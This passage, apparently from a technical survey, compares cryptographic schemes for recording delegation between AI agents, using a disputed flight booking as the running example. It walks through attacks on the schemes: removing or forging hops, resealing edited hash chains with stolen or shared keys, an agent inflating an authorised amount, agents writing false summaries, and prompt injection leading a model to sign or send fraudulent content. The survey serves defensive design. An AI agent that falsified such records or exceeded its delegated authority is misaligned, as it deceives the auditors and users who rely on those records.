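The agency could delete hop 1 as well, and the token would look as it did before any agent had received it.

Dalugoda added a section on this weakness to the August 2026 version. The October version limits the promise of tamper evidence to the hops that are present, and acknowledges that a token without its last hops "still passes integrity verification". It also recommends a check that takes little work: whoever receives a token should note which agent presented it, and an auditor should compare that agent with the one in the last hop. For example, if the airline noted that the agency's agent presented a token whose last hop names the user's agent, the auditor would see that a hop is missing.

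An agent in the middle of the chain can get around this check. For example, the agency's agent might give the fare search to a subagent, which adds a third hop reading "Chose business class". If the agency then deletes only that hop, its own agent is both the last one in the chain and the one presenting the token, so the two names match.

Catching this requires a record outside the token. Dalugoda suggests that an observer keep a signed note of the token's hash and the time they saw it. The note helps only if the observer saw the token after the subagent added its hop. Recording a hop count instead of the hash wouldn't be enough, because two agents that extend the same token at the same moment create two valid versions of equal length. The issuer could also track the latest version, since it signs every hop, but an auditor would then depend on the issuer's honesty and records.

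None of this catches a hop that nobody recorded, for example because the agency's agent passed its token to the subagent unchanged.

### One key for every hop

In version 0.1, the agency's agent sends hop 2 to the issuer instead of signing it. The issuer signs the hop with the same key as the root and returns the longer token. The March paper describes the chain as "multi-party-signed" in a comparison with other tokens, but its limitations section makes clear that one party signs everything.

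The October draft states that a hop signature therefore shows only that the issuer recorded a hop in an agent's name, not that the agent agreed to it or even knew about it. This is a serious defect in the flight dispute, because the company behind the user's agent is one of the suspects and it alone holds the key. It could invent a hop in which the agency ignores the price limit, or rewrite its own agent's hop. The agency's best defence would be an older copy of the token that has valid signatures and contradicts the new version.

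The shared key is also inconvenient because an agent can add a hop only when it can reach the issuer. Each recorded hand-off therefore requires an extra exchange of messages, and the agency has to ask another company to sign for its agent.

In March, Dalugoda promised that version 0.2 would tie hops to the agents' own keys. The format is still at 0.1, and the October draft keeps issuer signing as the baseline, with agents' keys planned as an option. The reason is that developers found it hard to correctly implement OAuth 1.0's requirement that every client program sign its requests, and OAuth 2.0 dropped the requirement.

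Under the planned option, each delegatee would get a fresh key for one task, and its delegator would sign the public half into the chain. An auditor could then work from the issuer's key to every other key without looking anything up. The design doesn't yet deal with a key stolen during the task. The revisions since March have clarified both weaknesses, the removable last hops and the shared key, but haven't fixed either in the token itself.

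### Scope, false summaries and stolen keys

HDP records the scope of a delegation but doesn't enforce it, so the token can't stop the agency's agent from buying a business-class ticket. The March paper had agents verify the chain before acting. The October draft forbids services to use the token in any access decision, even if the token is missing or broken. Alan Karp, who reviewed the draft, had argued that checking the token before an action would add a second access-control system alongside the real one, with its own vulnerabilities.

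An auditor can compare the summaries with the original request, but can't check that each agent passed on no more authority than it had received, because a hop has no field for authority. An agent that wants to delegate only part of its scope has to ask the issuer for a new token.

A false summary can also pass every test, because the issuer signs whatever sentence the agent submits. Dalugoda recommends that a component outside the agent's control, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the hop instead. Version 0.1 has no field for identifying this component, so the component must name itself in the summary. Unless the issuer checks who submitted the hop, a dishonest agent could presumably put the gateway's name in its own summary.

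An agent can record a true summary in the wrong token. Suppose the agency's agent is also working for a second traveller, Carol, who allows business class. If it books the expensive seat for the first traveller but records the booking in Carol's token, the booking looks authorised. Dalugoda acknowledges that HDP can't detect this, and merely forbids agents to do it.

The March paper leaves theft of the issuer's key out of its threat model. A thief with the key can write a whole token for any user, including every hop, and choose the times, since the signer only declares them. An auditor who knows that the theft happened in June still can't trust a token dated May unless someone else has held a copy since then. The October draft requires issuers to store the key in a secure place and to keep a history of compromised keys. (Agents have no keys of their own in this version, so there are none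 to steal.)

HDP also does not keep the token's contents secret. In the flight case, the airline would learn from the token that the user is willing to pay up to €150, which a buyer would rather not tell a seller. An agent may remove the principal field before it forwards the token, but then nobody can check the root signature. Version 0.1 has no way to hide only the price.

### Offline checks and the problem of revocation

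An auditor needs only the issuer's 32-byte public key to check an HDP token. Dalugoda points out that the check works offline, and years later without the issuer's help. A registry, in contrast, can go out of service, and its operator can see who is checking which token.

A drawback of the March design was that tokens could not be revoked. If the user changed their mind, a service with no connection to the user could not find out. Tokens expired after 24 hours by default, and Dalugoda advised lifetimes of minutes where security mattered more. A later version told each verifier to keep its own list of revoked tokens. The October draft removes revocation on the grounds that the token grants no permission that could be revoked. The agent's permission is instead cancelled through the access token.

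That is reasonable for permissions, but the record can still mislead an auditor. When a user changes a request, the issuer can make a second token that refers back to the first, but the first does not refer to the second. An auditor who received only the first token would find a valid authorisation and no sign that the user had changed the request.

### Agent Identity Protocol: a token that also grants authority

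Dalugoda accepts that where agents already use capability tokens, which grant authority to whoever rightfully holds them, those tokens record the authority an agent exercised better than HDP does. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) builds the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) on this kind of token, combining permission and record in an append-only series of signed blocks.

The system acting for the user signs the token's first block, which sets the scope, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a block signed with its own key. This block identifies the delegator and delegatee, gives the purpose, and can only narrow the limits set by earlier blocks. In Prakash's example, a user's system allows web search and email with a budget of $5. The main agent delegates only web search, with a budget of $1, to a research agent at another company. The search server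 checks the signatures and limits before it answers, and would refuse a request to send email.

Unlike HDP, AIP therefore includes the delegator's own signature and a scope for each hop. The delegatee still doesn't sign that it accepted the task. It can add an optional final block with the cost and a hash of the result, but this is only its own claim unless the delegator or an outside reviewer countersigns the result. If a token has no final block, the agent may have failed, or it may have finished without reporting.

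The verifier doesn't add up what an agent has spent, so an agent with a $150 budget might buy two $150 seats unless other software tracks the total.

Prakash wrote the protocol in two programming languages and measured both. Each delegation block takes 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five delegations takes less than a millisecond. In ten runs where one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds (0.086%) to jobs that took about 2.7 seconds. Ten runs are few, but more would hardly change the conclusion because the language model takes so much longer than the cryptography. Dalugoda only estimates HDP's speed, at under 2 milliseconds to verify ten hops.

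The security results are less informative. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while an ordinary signed token rejected 400. The other 200 broke AIP's limit on chain depth or its requirement that every delegation state a purpose, and ordinary tokens have neither rule. Repeating each attack 100 times also adds little to trying it once, because the software follows fixed rules. The tests included a blank purpose but not a false one, which would probably pass because AIP only requires that the text isn't empty.

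AIP needs no central registry, though a server may have to fetch the signer's public key from the signer's website. Prakash mostly replaces revocation with tokens that expire in less than an hour. A deployer with stricter needs can publish a list of revoked keys.

### Intent Provenance Protocol: a registry that can stop the job

*Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)*, a July draft by Haberkamp (2026), lets a user withdraw authority while agents are still working. Every token identifies a revocation registry. Agents must check it before they act, by default every five seconds, and should check again immediately before a payment. If the user cancels the flight search at 10:05, the registry revokes the user's token and every token derived from it, and the agency's agent should find out within seconds.

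If the registry is unreachable, agents must stop unless the token allows a grace period. An outage at the registry could halt every booking that depends on it, but a longer grace period would let a cancelled agent continue for longer.

The registry receives a hash of each token's identifier, which Haberkamp intends to protect against an operator mapping all active tokens. But the registry must also keep a full record of which tokens were derived from which, so that it can revoke related tokens together. Even without names, its operator could still see how many times a job had changed hands and when its agents were active.

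Like AIP, IPP lets agents narrow their authority but never widen it. How well its limits work depends on the values someone sets. In Haberkamp's main example, a finance chief's agent makes eleven transfers totaling $340 million, an average of about $31 million each. The draft's sample token for a similar instruction caps a single transaction at $50 million, so all eleven could pass. The draft defines a cap on the total, but the sample doesn't use it.

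IPP avoids HDP's shared key by having agents sign their own records. But an agent must add its record before it acts, even though the record includes a field for whether the action succeeded. Haberkamp describes the records as cryptographically linked, but the sample record has no hash of the one before it, so someone might be able to remove a record, even from the middle, and leave the others valid.

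Every IPP token must also contain a "Genesis Seal", a signature made with Haberkamp's own key. To verify it, a checker fetches the specification and the public key from Haberkamp's website. The seal proves who wrote the protocol, but it doesn't help an auditor find out who took a particular action, such as booking business class.

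## Records signed by both parties to a hand-off

In the flight dispute, the agency could deny giving the booking to the airline, or the airline could deny accepting it. An HDP token can't settle this because its issuer signs every hop. The Agent Identity Protocol can't either, because only the delegator signs a hand-off. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes records that both sides sign whenever a task passes from one deployer to another.

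They want an investigator to be able to establish which deployer released the exact bytes of the text or file an agent sent out, and whether the delegator authorised that particular hand-off. An access token establishes neither. It might show that the airline's agent had permission to take bookings, but a server issued it before the agent wrote anything, so it can't show who released what the agent wrote. It also may not show that the agency chose this airline for this job.

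Each question needs its own evidence. The airline may really have released a ticket that the agency never asked for, or the agency may have asked for a ticket that someone later altered.

### Why the deployer's software signs the output

The deployer's runtime, the ordinary software that runs the agent, hashes each output and signs the hash before sending the output on. The language model never holds the key and doesn't fill in any of the signed fields.

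Liu and Yu keep the key in the runtime, where the model can't use it, because outsiders can manipulate the model. A web page can contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if the user had written them, an attack known as prompt injection. If the model could use the key, such a page might get it to sign a false statement. Hidden instructions can still change what the model writes, but not what the runtime records about it.

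A signed output may still be harmful. If hidden instructions lead the airline's agent to send the traveller a fake payment page, the runtime signs the fake page like any other output. The signature helps only afterwards, because the airline can't plausibly deny that the page came from its systems. To stop such a page, a deployer needs a separate check before release.

Each record names the deployer and the agent, and gives the time of creation, the expiry time, the previous record, the position in the chain, the hash of the output and a random number that the runtime uses only once. To check an output, an investigator's software does the following:

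1. Look up the deployer's public key in a list of approved deployers, and make sure that nobody has revoked it.
2. Verify the signature and the dates.
3. Hash the output and compare the result with the hash in the record.
4. Reject the record if its random number has come up before.

The last step works only within one checker's memory, so a second checker would still accept a record that the first had already seen.

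A message from one agent to another can also count as an output, which matters for the word "cheap". Suppose the user's agent wrote "any fare" to the agency and its runtime signed the hash of that message. If the agency keeps the message, it can later show that the message matches the hash, so the deployer can't claim its agent wrote "under €150". The record contains only the hash, so someone has to keep the message itself.

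All this assumes that the runtime is honest, but the company under suspicion controls it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects to records of this kind for that reason, and proposes that the service receiving an agent's call should sign a receipt for what it observed. In Liu and Yu's design, the recipient can partly defend itself by hashing each output on arrival and refusing any that doesn't match its record. But the recipient can't know about outputs that the runtime sent elsewhere without signing them.

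The prototype also doesn't number the outputs within a session. A deployer can label a record as covering one turn or one tool call, but a checker can't tell from the records whether any outputs are missing or out of order.

### Three ways to link a record to its delegator

For the second question, each record has to identify the hand-off it came from. Liu and Yu compare three designs.

The signed linked list works like the hash chain in the three-record flight example, except that the delegatee signs the record of each hand-off.

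The Merkle variant replaces the hash of the previous record with the root of a Merkle tree over all earlier records in the chain. Liu and Yu's checker always reads the complete chain to find missing records, so the tree's short proofs don't help and the tree adds computation.

The third design is a co-signed graph. (Liu and Yu call it a DAG, a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of records whose links all run one way and never form a loop.) When a task passes between two deployers, both sign the same statement, here called t:

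```
t = [ fixed label,
      H(delegator's record),
      delegatee's record, with its list of signatures left empty ]

signatures on the hand-off = Sign(delegator's key, t), Sign(delegatee's key, t)
```

The label stops anyone from presenting the signatures as part of another protocol. The list of signatures has to be empty at this stage because a signature can't cover itself. Once both signatures are in the list, the delegatee signs the finished record. A hand-off between two agents of the same deployer needs only that deployer's signature.

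The delegator's record contains the hash of its own output, so t also covers the wording of the request, provided that the runtime treated the request as an output. This protects the user's deployer if its agent did write "cheap". Without the agency's signature on t, the deployer could have made up a suitable message and record after the complaint. By signing t, the agency accepted a hand-off that refers to this exact message, and its only excuse would be that it never compared the message with the hash.

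### Claiming a false delegator

Imagine that a thief steals the airline's signing key and wants it to look as if the agency ordered a business-class seat. Against the linked list, the thief needs four steps:

1. Get hold of any genuine record signed by the agency. Records travel with the jobs they describe, so they aren't secret.
2. Hash that record.
3. Write a new airline record that contains this hash, the hash of a business-class ticket, a new random number and a position one place after the agency's record.
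4. Sign the new record with the stolen key.

A checker finds the airline on its list, verifies the signature, and confirms that the hash of the agency's record matches the one in the new record and that the position is correct. The checker accepts the new record, so the agency now appears to have ordered a seat it knew nothing about. To attack the Merkle variant, the thief computes a new root in step 2 and otherwise does the same.

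The thief still needs the agency's signature on t to forge a record in the co-signed graph. Copying one from an earlier booking doesn't work, because that signature covers the earlier booking's random number and output hash. The checker finds no valid signature from the agency and rejects the record.

The airline could carry out the same attack with its own key, so the attack matters in a dispute between firms even if nobody has stolen a key. Theft is realistic too. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could access the main database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using a key found in the website's code. The database held around 1.5 million agents' passwords, enough to impersonate popular agents. These weren't signing keys, but a careless deployer could easily store signing keys the same way.

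Liu and Yu also work out what happens when an attacker has other keys:

| Keys the attacker has | What the attacker tries | Linked list and Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delegatee's | Name a false delegator | Accepted | Rejected |
| The delegator's | Change the delegator's record after the delegatee has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One deployer's | Rewrite that deployer's own records at the end of a chain | Accepted | Accepted |
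| Both parties' | Invent a hand-off between them | Accepted | Accepted |

The second attack fails everywhere because the delegatee's record still contains the old hash, while the third succeeds everywhere because nobody outside the company has signed anything. If the agency splits its work among five of its own agents, it can rewrite the records of everything they did, unless an outsider, such as the operator of an independent log, holds an earlier copy or hash.

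In both of the weaker designs, only the delegatee signs. Liu and Yu don't test a chain that only the delegator signs, as in Prakash's protocol. A thief with the delegatee's key couldn't name a false delegator there either. But a thief with the delegator's key could name any company as the delegatee, and that company couldn't show that it never took the job. This second kind of theft, which the paper's comparison omits, is the better argument for requiring two signatures.

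The signatures also have to come from different keys. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests what happens when several parties share one. Its example is a made-up insurance claim that passes from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. A code computed from a shared secret protected the authorisation details, and the hospital's agent knew the secret because it had to check the code. The hospital's agent raised the authorised amount from €120 to €9,000, computed a new code and signed its request with its own key, and the request passed every check at the insurer.

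Anyone who can check a code of this type can also create one, so the code shows only that somebody in the group wrote the amount. If the original delegator had signed the €120 with a private key, the hospital could have checked the signature but couldn't have produced one for €9,000.

### The theorem and its proof

Liu and Yu state their main result as a game. A referee creates keys for all the deployers and gives the attacker one delegatee's key. The attacker may also collect the other deployers' signatures on legitimate hand-offs. The attacker wins if a checker accepts a hand-off that the delegator never signed and the delegator's key is still secret.

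The attacker wins with probability 1 against the linked list and the Merkle variant by following the four steps above. The probability of winning against the co-signed graph is negligible, which in cryptography means that it falls so fast towards zero as keys get longer that nobody can exploit it.

The proof assumes that an attacker has gotten a false hand-off accepted into the co-signed graph. That hand-off contains a valid signature from the delegator on a statement the delegator never signed. One possibility is that the attacker forged the signature without the key, which would break the signature scheme, Ed25519. The only other possibility is that the attacker found a different record with the same hash and reused an old signature, which would break the hash function, SHA-256. Cryptographers believe that neither is feasible.

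The argument is sound, but the theorem covers only whether the delegator signed the hand-off, not whether the delegator had the authority to make it or whether a key was recently revoked. If the user had forbidden business class and the agency ordered it anyway, both signatures on the order would still be valid.

Donno and colleagues found the same gap in their prototype. They altered the hand-off from the patient's agent to the hospital so that it included permission to approve the reimbursement. The part of the checker that examines the delegation path accepted the change because it compared the names along the path but not the permissions. This was the only one of the 15 attacks in their main test that succeeded. A second signature wouldn't have helped, since both parties can sign a hand-off that grants too much.

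### Tests on altered records

Liu and Yu then tested whether their software performs the checks that the theory requires. They altered chains of records in five ways. In terms of the flight, the alterations were:

- adding a record that didn't come from any hand-off in the chain
- removing the agency's record and linking the airline directly to the user's agent
- moving the airline's record into another traveller's chain
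- changing an early record after later ones had referred to it
- creating more sub-tasks than the delegator's limit allows.

They ran each of the five attacks 1,000 times against each of the three designs, for a total of 15,000 altered chains. They then reran the first four attacks with the full set of checks, including the output hash and the expiry time, for another 12,000. They tested the fifth attack separately from the full checks because it requires the checker to keep count of sub-tasks. The checker accepted none of the 27,000 altered chains.

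For each pairing of a design with an attack, zero acceptances in 1,000 attempts gives a statistical upper limit of 0.38% on the acceptance rate. Liu and Yu warn against reading this as a bound on security. They chose the attacks from a fixed list, whereas a real attacker would look for one that isn't on it. The theory also predicts that every attempt will fail while the keys are secret. An acceptance would have revealed a mistake in the program, such as a missing comparison, so the test checks the implementation. To keep crashes from counting as rejections, Liu and Yu stopped the experiment whenever the checker failed unexpectedly.

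The test doesn't help anyone choose between the designs, because all three did equally well. They differ only when an attacker has a key.

Liu and Yu had previously let language models devise attacks, which could have found some that weren't on the list. They don't count those results as evidence because the surviving files lack the prompts and they have since changed the record format. A new test with attacks devised by language models would be more informative than another 27,000 fixed alterations.

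The five also don't include removing the last record from a chain, which is the main weakness of HDP tokens. Each record contains its signed position, so a checker that receives only two records, the last marked as third, can detect that one is missing. But if someone removes the third record from a chain of three, the remaining two have the correct positions, so the shorter chain would presumably pass. An investigator who starts from the disputed ticket would still notice, because no remaining record would match the ticket's hash. The gap is therefore most serious for a subagent whose work never reaches the customer under its own name.

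### Live tasks and cloud machines

Liu and Yu measured the delay in a realistic job by running three programs on one laptop. A delegator found a delegatee through its published description and sent it a task. The delegatee fetched some evidence from a tool, and a small language model on the same laptop wrote the answer. After ten warm-up tasks per condition, they ran 30 tasks under each of three conditions, rotating the order of the conditions so that none always came first.

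| | No evidence | Linked list | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 770.8 ms | 826.2 ms | 813.1 ms |
| Evidence per task | 0 bytes | 1,868 bytes | 2,096 bytes |
| Valid tasks that passed | No records to check | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claim signed only with the delegatee's key | Nothing to check | Accepted | Rejected |

Co-signing added 42.3 ms, or 5.5%, to the average task. Tasks with the linked list took even longer, although it needs two fewer signatures and no reply from the delegator. Differences of this size are therefore probably mostly ordinary variation between runs, which 30 tasks are too few to average out. The separate timings are more useful. Creating the co-signed record took 11.6 ms and checking it in full took 16.7 ms, while the model took 681.3 ms to write its answer.

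A separate test covered the links alone, on chains five deep. The average check took 24.3 microseconds for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. Checking the graph took about 20 times as long as checking the list, but the difference was less than half a millisecond.

Another test ran the delegator's signer, the delegatee's signer and a coordinator on three Amazon cloud machines in different availability zones, which are physically separate sites. The coordinator had only public keys. All 1,000 hand-offs produced valid records, and each record took an average of 3.651 ms to create and 5.015 ms to check. The system also rejected a reused record, an unregistered delegator and a revoked delegatee's key, and it created no record when the delegator refused to sign.

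These times leave out encrypted connections, the key-storage services that a large company would normally use, and the language model. Liu and Yu also ran all three machines themselves. Agreeing on a signature would presumably be harder for two companies with separate software and legal teams.

### When the delegator signs

The statement t contains the hash of the delegatee's output, so the delegator can't sign it until that output exists. In the live tests, the delegatee asked for the second signature only after its model had written the answer. The signature therefore confirms the hand-off only after the work is done, although Liu and Yu describe it as authorisation.

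This hardly matters for a draft email, because the delegatee can discard the draft if the delegator refuses to sign. But an airline may already have sold the seat by the time the agency refuses. The agency would also have a reason to refuse once it saw that the booking had gone wrong, and the airline would then have issued a ticket without a co-signed record.

The delegator must also be online. If it refuses or takes too long, Liu and Yu's system treats the hand-off as failed. They suggest that a deployer could queue the request, but then the job has to wait.

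The delegatee could also withhold the record, because it signs last and can keep the completed copy to itself. If the delegator signed last, it could do the same. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) cites a known result that two parties can't exchange signatures fairly without a third party they both trust.

Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes that each party sign its own statement at its own time. In the flight case, it would work like this:

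1. The agency signs a request that names the airline, the terms and a period of validity.
2. The airline verifies who the agency is and compares the request with its own rules.
3. The airline signs a statement of what it did, which contains the hash of the request. It also signs one if it declined.
4. Each company signs an acknowledgment that it has received the other's statement.

The agency is now bound to its request before the airline sells anything, which is the main advantage over Liu and Yu's sequence. An acknowledgment confirms only receipt, so the agency can sign it and still dispute what the airline did.

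Either company can stop halfway, but the draft makes this visible. The agency can register its signed request with an outside log and mark it as undelivered, unanswered within the time limit, or refused a countersignature. Mih treats these marks as weaker evidence than a signed refusal to sell the ticket. If the two companies are never online together, a relay can store and forward the signed statements without being able to read them.

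The relay would remove much of the inconvenience in Liu and Yu's design. A deployer could also use both a signed request before the purchase and a co-signed record after it. However, Mih's draft doesn't yet define its message format, and it leaves links between successive hand-offs, which Liu and Yu's design already includes, for a later version.

### Two keys under one person's control

If the agency and the airline cooperate, they can sign a false record of the hand-off between them. For example, they could both sign that the agency asked for economy and that no economy seats were left. The checker would accept this record in all three of Liu and Yu's designs. The two companies still couldn't change the record of what the user's agent asked of the agency, because that record needs a signature from the agent's deployer. Two parties can therefore falsify only the hand-offs between them.

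One person can also sign as both parties. If anyone can register, a fraudster could invent a travel agency, sign as both the agency and its supplier, and present a valid hand-off between them. Liu and Yu rely on a registry that admits only genuine deployers, and they accept that their design doesn't work with open registration. Mih requires a credential from an authority that the checker already trusts, and rules out accepting whatever key a company uses on first contact.

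Neither proposal explains who should run such a registry for thousands of companies. Figuera reports that Signet, a project in which tool servers already sign their responses to agents, keeps its list of trusted keys in a hand-edited file.

Even two genuine companies may not have independent keys. IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026), a draft format that lets the caller sign the same receipt as the agent that did the work, notes that the value of the second signature depends on the keys being controlled separately. If the agency and the airline rent their agents from one platform that stores both keys, an employee of the platform could sign for both companies. A breach like Moltbook's would let an outsider do the same.

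## Logs kept by an independent party

A deployer can rewrite the records of what its own agents did because nobody outside the company has signed them or kept a copy. Several designs therefore give part of the log, sometimes just a hash, to someone with no stake in any dispute.

### Resealing a chain of four records

Brian Kuan's halo-record is a free Python package that records each of an agent's actions in a hash chain. The package's page, *halo-record*, advertises "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", but also states that the operator "can delete the bad day and re-seal the chain", which means recomputing every hash after the deletion.

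Suppose the booking agency keeps such a chain, with these four records and invented four-character hashes:

| Record | Contents | Hash of the previous record | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's agent asks for economy, under €150 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | The agency asks the airline for one seat, any class | 3fa1 | 9c20 |
| 3 | The airline offers business class for €640 | 9c20 | 71be |
| 4 | The agency accepts | 71be | e05d |

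If an employee only deletes record 2, a checker will notice, because record 3 still contains 9c20 and no remaining record has that hash. The employee therefore has to do a little more:

1. Delete record 2.
2. Write 3fa1, the hash of record 1, into record 3, and hash record 3 again. The result is b48c.
3. Write b48c into record 4 and hash that again. The result is 27d9.

The file now has three records whose links all match, so it passes. The employee doesn't need a key, because the package doesn't use one. Kuan presents this as an advantage, since anyone can check a chain without a secret, but it also lets anyone who can write to the file reseal it.

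An operator who holds its own chain can edit or reorder the records and then recompute the hashes. The employee, for example, could keep all four records, change record 2 to "one economy seat" and recompute the hashes from there. A reader raised this problem in *Show HN*, the discussion of the package's launch on the forum Hacker News. Kuan's page wrongly claims that a chain held by its operator still proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. Such a chain reveals accidental damage and clumsy edits, but it proves very little against a suspect who holds it.

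*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents that has the same weakness. The format is otherwise well suited to delegation. Its record type for hand-offs gives the delegatee, how thoroughly the delegatee's identity was verified, a hash of the task description and, optionally, the constraints. Each record contains the ID and hash of the previous one, and the last record of a session can give the number of records and a hash computed from all the earlier hashes. An operator hiding a hand-off would have to recompute more values than in halo-record, but a short script could do it. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who can change all the later records can insert a false one unnoticed.

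Deleting the end of a session takes even less work. Sharif recommends a closing record but doesn't require one. A session without one counts as "orphaned", as it would after a crash, so the agency could delete a session's last few records and blame a crash.

### What the operator's signature changes

Sharif's format allows a signature on each record. The signatures stop an intruder without the key from resealing the chain, but they don't stop the agency, which can sign every record again.

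Signatures become useful against the agency once an outsider has a copy of a signed record. Suppose the airline kept the agency's signed record 4 from the day of the booking. If the agency later produces a different record 4, the airline has two contradictory statements signed with the same key. The agency would have to claim that someone stole its key. Without signatures, it could accuse the airline of inventing the older record.

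When an outside authority has confirmed an agent's identity, Sharif recommends that a separate component write the log and sign it with its own key. Sharif argues that this component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". But in the draft's worked example, a gateway at acme.example records the actions of a payment agent at acme.example. This usefully protects the log from an agent taken over by malicious instructions, but the same company controls both programs and both keys.

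### Receipts and consistency proofs

A transparency log adds a signature that the deployer can't produce. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define a general architecture for such logs, known as SCITT. They designed it for signed statements about software, such as test results, but it can handle other kinds of statement. For a delegation record, it would work like this:

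1. The agency signs the record and submits it to the log's operator.
2. The operator checks that the record meets the log's published rules for admission.
3. The operator adds the record to the log. If the log is a Merkle tree, this creates a new root, which the operator signs.
4. The operator returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the record.

Anyone with the log operator's public key can check the receipt offline. If the agency reseals its own file afterwards, the receipt for record 2 will still verify, and the log will have an entry that the agency's file lacks.

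However, the log's operator could now do what the agency did before, and rebuild the whole tree without record 2. Consistency proofs exist to detect this. Take the tree of eight records from the introduction, and suppose an auditor stored its root when it had only six. That old root was the hash of H1234 and H56 joined together. To prove that the log has only grown since then, the operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78, and the auditor does the following:

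1. Join H1234 and H56, hash the result, and compare it with the stored root.
2. Join H56 and H78, and hash the result to get H5678.
3. Join H1234 and H5678, hash the result, and compare it with the new root.

If the operator has changed record 2, H1234 now has an old value and a new one. The old value passes the first comparison but fails the last, and the new value fails the first. The operator can't find a value that passes both comparisons unless it breaks the hash function. Like an inclusion proof, a consistency proof grows by about one hash when the log doubles.

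The check works only if someone has kept an old root and the log supports the check. Birkholz and colleagues require only inclusion proofs in receipts and leave consistency proofs optional, so a log could follow the standard without offering outsiders a short way to check that its history has never been rewritten.

### Witnesses against a log with two histories

A dishonest log operator could also keep two trees from the start, and show the airline the one with record 2 and the traveller the one without it. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation. Each tree only grows, so both parties always receive valid consistency proofs. The airline and the traveller would discover the equivocation if they compared roots, but strangers in a dispute may never think to do so.

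A witness can compare roots on behalf of the airline and the traveller. It stores the latest root it has seen, requires a consistency proof before it accepts a newer one, and countersigns the roots that pass. If the airline and the traveller both insist on the same witness's signature, the operator can show them conflicting roots only if that witness signs both. Using several witnesses makes cheating harder still. If each root needs signatures from two of three witnesses, two conflicting roots need four signatures in total, so at least one witness has to sign both.

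One draft on agent registries, submitted to the IETF, uses witnesses in this way. It specifies that the registry is not a trusted party and has the witnesses publish their countersignatures where the registry can't control them.

The witness in halo-record does a simpler job. From time to time it stores the number of records and the latest hash. For the agency's chain, it would store 4 and e05d. The resealed chain has three records, so it doesn't match the stored count. If the employee had edited record 2 instead, the chain would still have four records, but its last hash would be different. The witness doesn't see the records' contents, so it learns only how quickly the agency's log grows.

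The more often the witness visits, the less time the agency has to tamper with a new record. If the witness comes at noon and at one o'clock, the agency has until one to change and reseal a record written at 12:05. The witness can show that a record has been deleted but can't restore it, so the traveller still wouldn't know what the agency asked the airline for.

Kuan's software lets vendors run their own witness, but he points out that customers have no reason to trust it. He plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, as Help Net Security's *Halo-record* also reports, so he gains if customers reject the free alternative. He is still right that a vendor can't vouch for itself, but customers may not need to buy anything. The airline could store the agency's record count and latest hash whenever a request arrives. This would cost the airline almost nothing, and if other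 companies did the same, the agency would have a witness in every company it deals with.

### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

Birkholz and colleagues cite Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, as an existing example of what they define. Certificates confirm that a public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers trust many companies to issue them. In 2011, an intruder at one of these companies, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, issued a false certificate for Google. Google had no list of issued certificates in which it could have spotted the false one.

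Issuers now submit certificates to public logs, and website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never ordered. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a public certificate if it lacks signed evidence of logging. An issuer can still create a certificate in secret, but most visitors' browsers won't accept it.

Agents' logs have no equivalent of the browser, which can reject a website's certificate if it lacks a receipt from a log. The airline will sell the seat whether or not the agency has registered its request, so the agency can leave out an embarrassing hand-off without losing the sale. An airline could demand a receipt with every request, but it would turn away paying customers until most agencies had adopted the system. Chrome could impose such a rule because it had so many users, and no company seems to have similar power over agents today.

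Certificates are also public, so Google can search a log for its own name. A log of people's trips has to be private, which makes it hard for a traveller to look for hand-offs an agent made in their name without permission. The precedent is therefore good evidence that the cryptography works on a large scale, but weaker evidence that a log of delegations would be complete.

### The SCITT profile for AI agents

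*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the SCITT architecture to agents. The deployer, which the draft calls the Agent Operator, signs a record of each important action. An independent company, the Evidence Custodian, runs the log and issues the receipts. Auditors, regulators, insurers or the other party to a deal should then be able to check the records without the deployer's cooperation.

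The record is called an AgentInteractionRecord. In the April 2026 version it has more than 30 fields, and these are the most relevant to the flight:

| Field | Required? | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| operator_id | Yes | The booking agency |
| agent_id | Yes | agency-agent |
| action_type | Yes | payment_execution |
| input_hash | Yes | Hash of the request that the agency's agent received |
| outcome_hash | Yes | Hash of what it produced |
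| principal_id | No | traveller-482 |
| delegation_chain | No | References to credentials that link the traveller to the agent |
| consumer_instructions | No | Economy, under €150 |
| parent_record_id | No | The earlier action that led to this one |

Every field that describes the delegation is optional. Emirdag defines three levels of identity, and a log needs to enforce only the lowest, which requires the IDs of the agent and the operator and a valid signature. A record at this level could prove that the agency's agent paid for a business-class seat without showing who asked for it.

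The profile also covers only "material" actions. These include payments, contracts, access to regulated data, decisions that affect a person's rights, and changes to outside systems that are hard to undo. Paying for the seat is material, but telling a subagent to search for fares probably isn't. None of the draft's eight action types is a hand-off, although a deployer can define its own types. Sharif's format does have a record type for hand-offs, but it has no field for the principal.

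#### The chain and its rules

Each agent has its own chain. The deployer computes two hashes for every record, where the double bars mean that the values are joined end to end:

```
content_hash = SHA-256(record)
chain_hash   = SHA-256(content_hash || prev_chain_hash ||
                       action_timestamp_ms || agent_id)
```

These values go into a signed header together with a sequence number, which starts at zero and rises by one with each record. A checker then takes four steps:

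1. Hash the record and compare the result with the content hash in the header.
2. Recompute the chain hash from the four values in the header.
3. Verify the deployer's signature.
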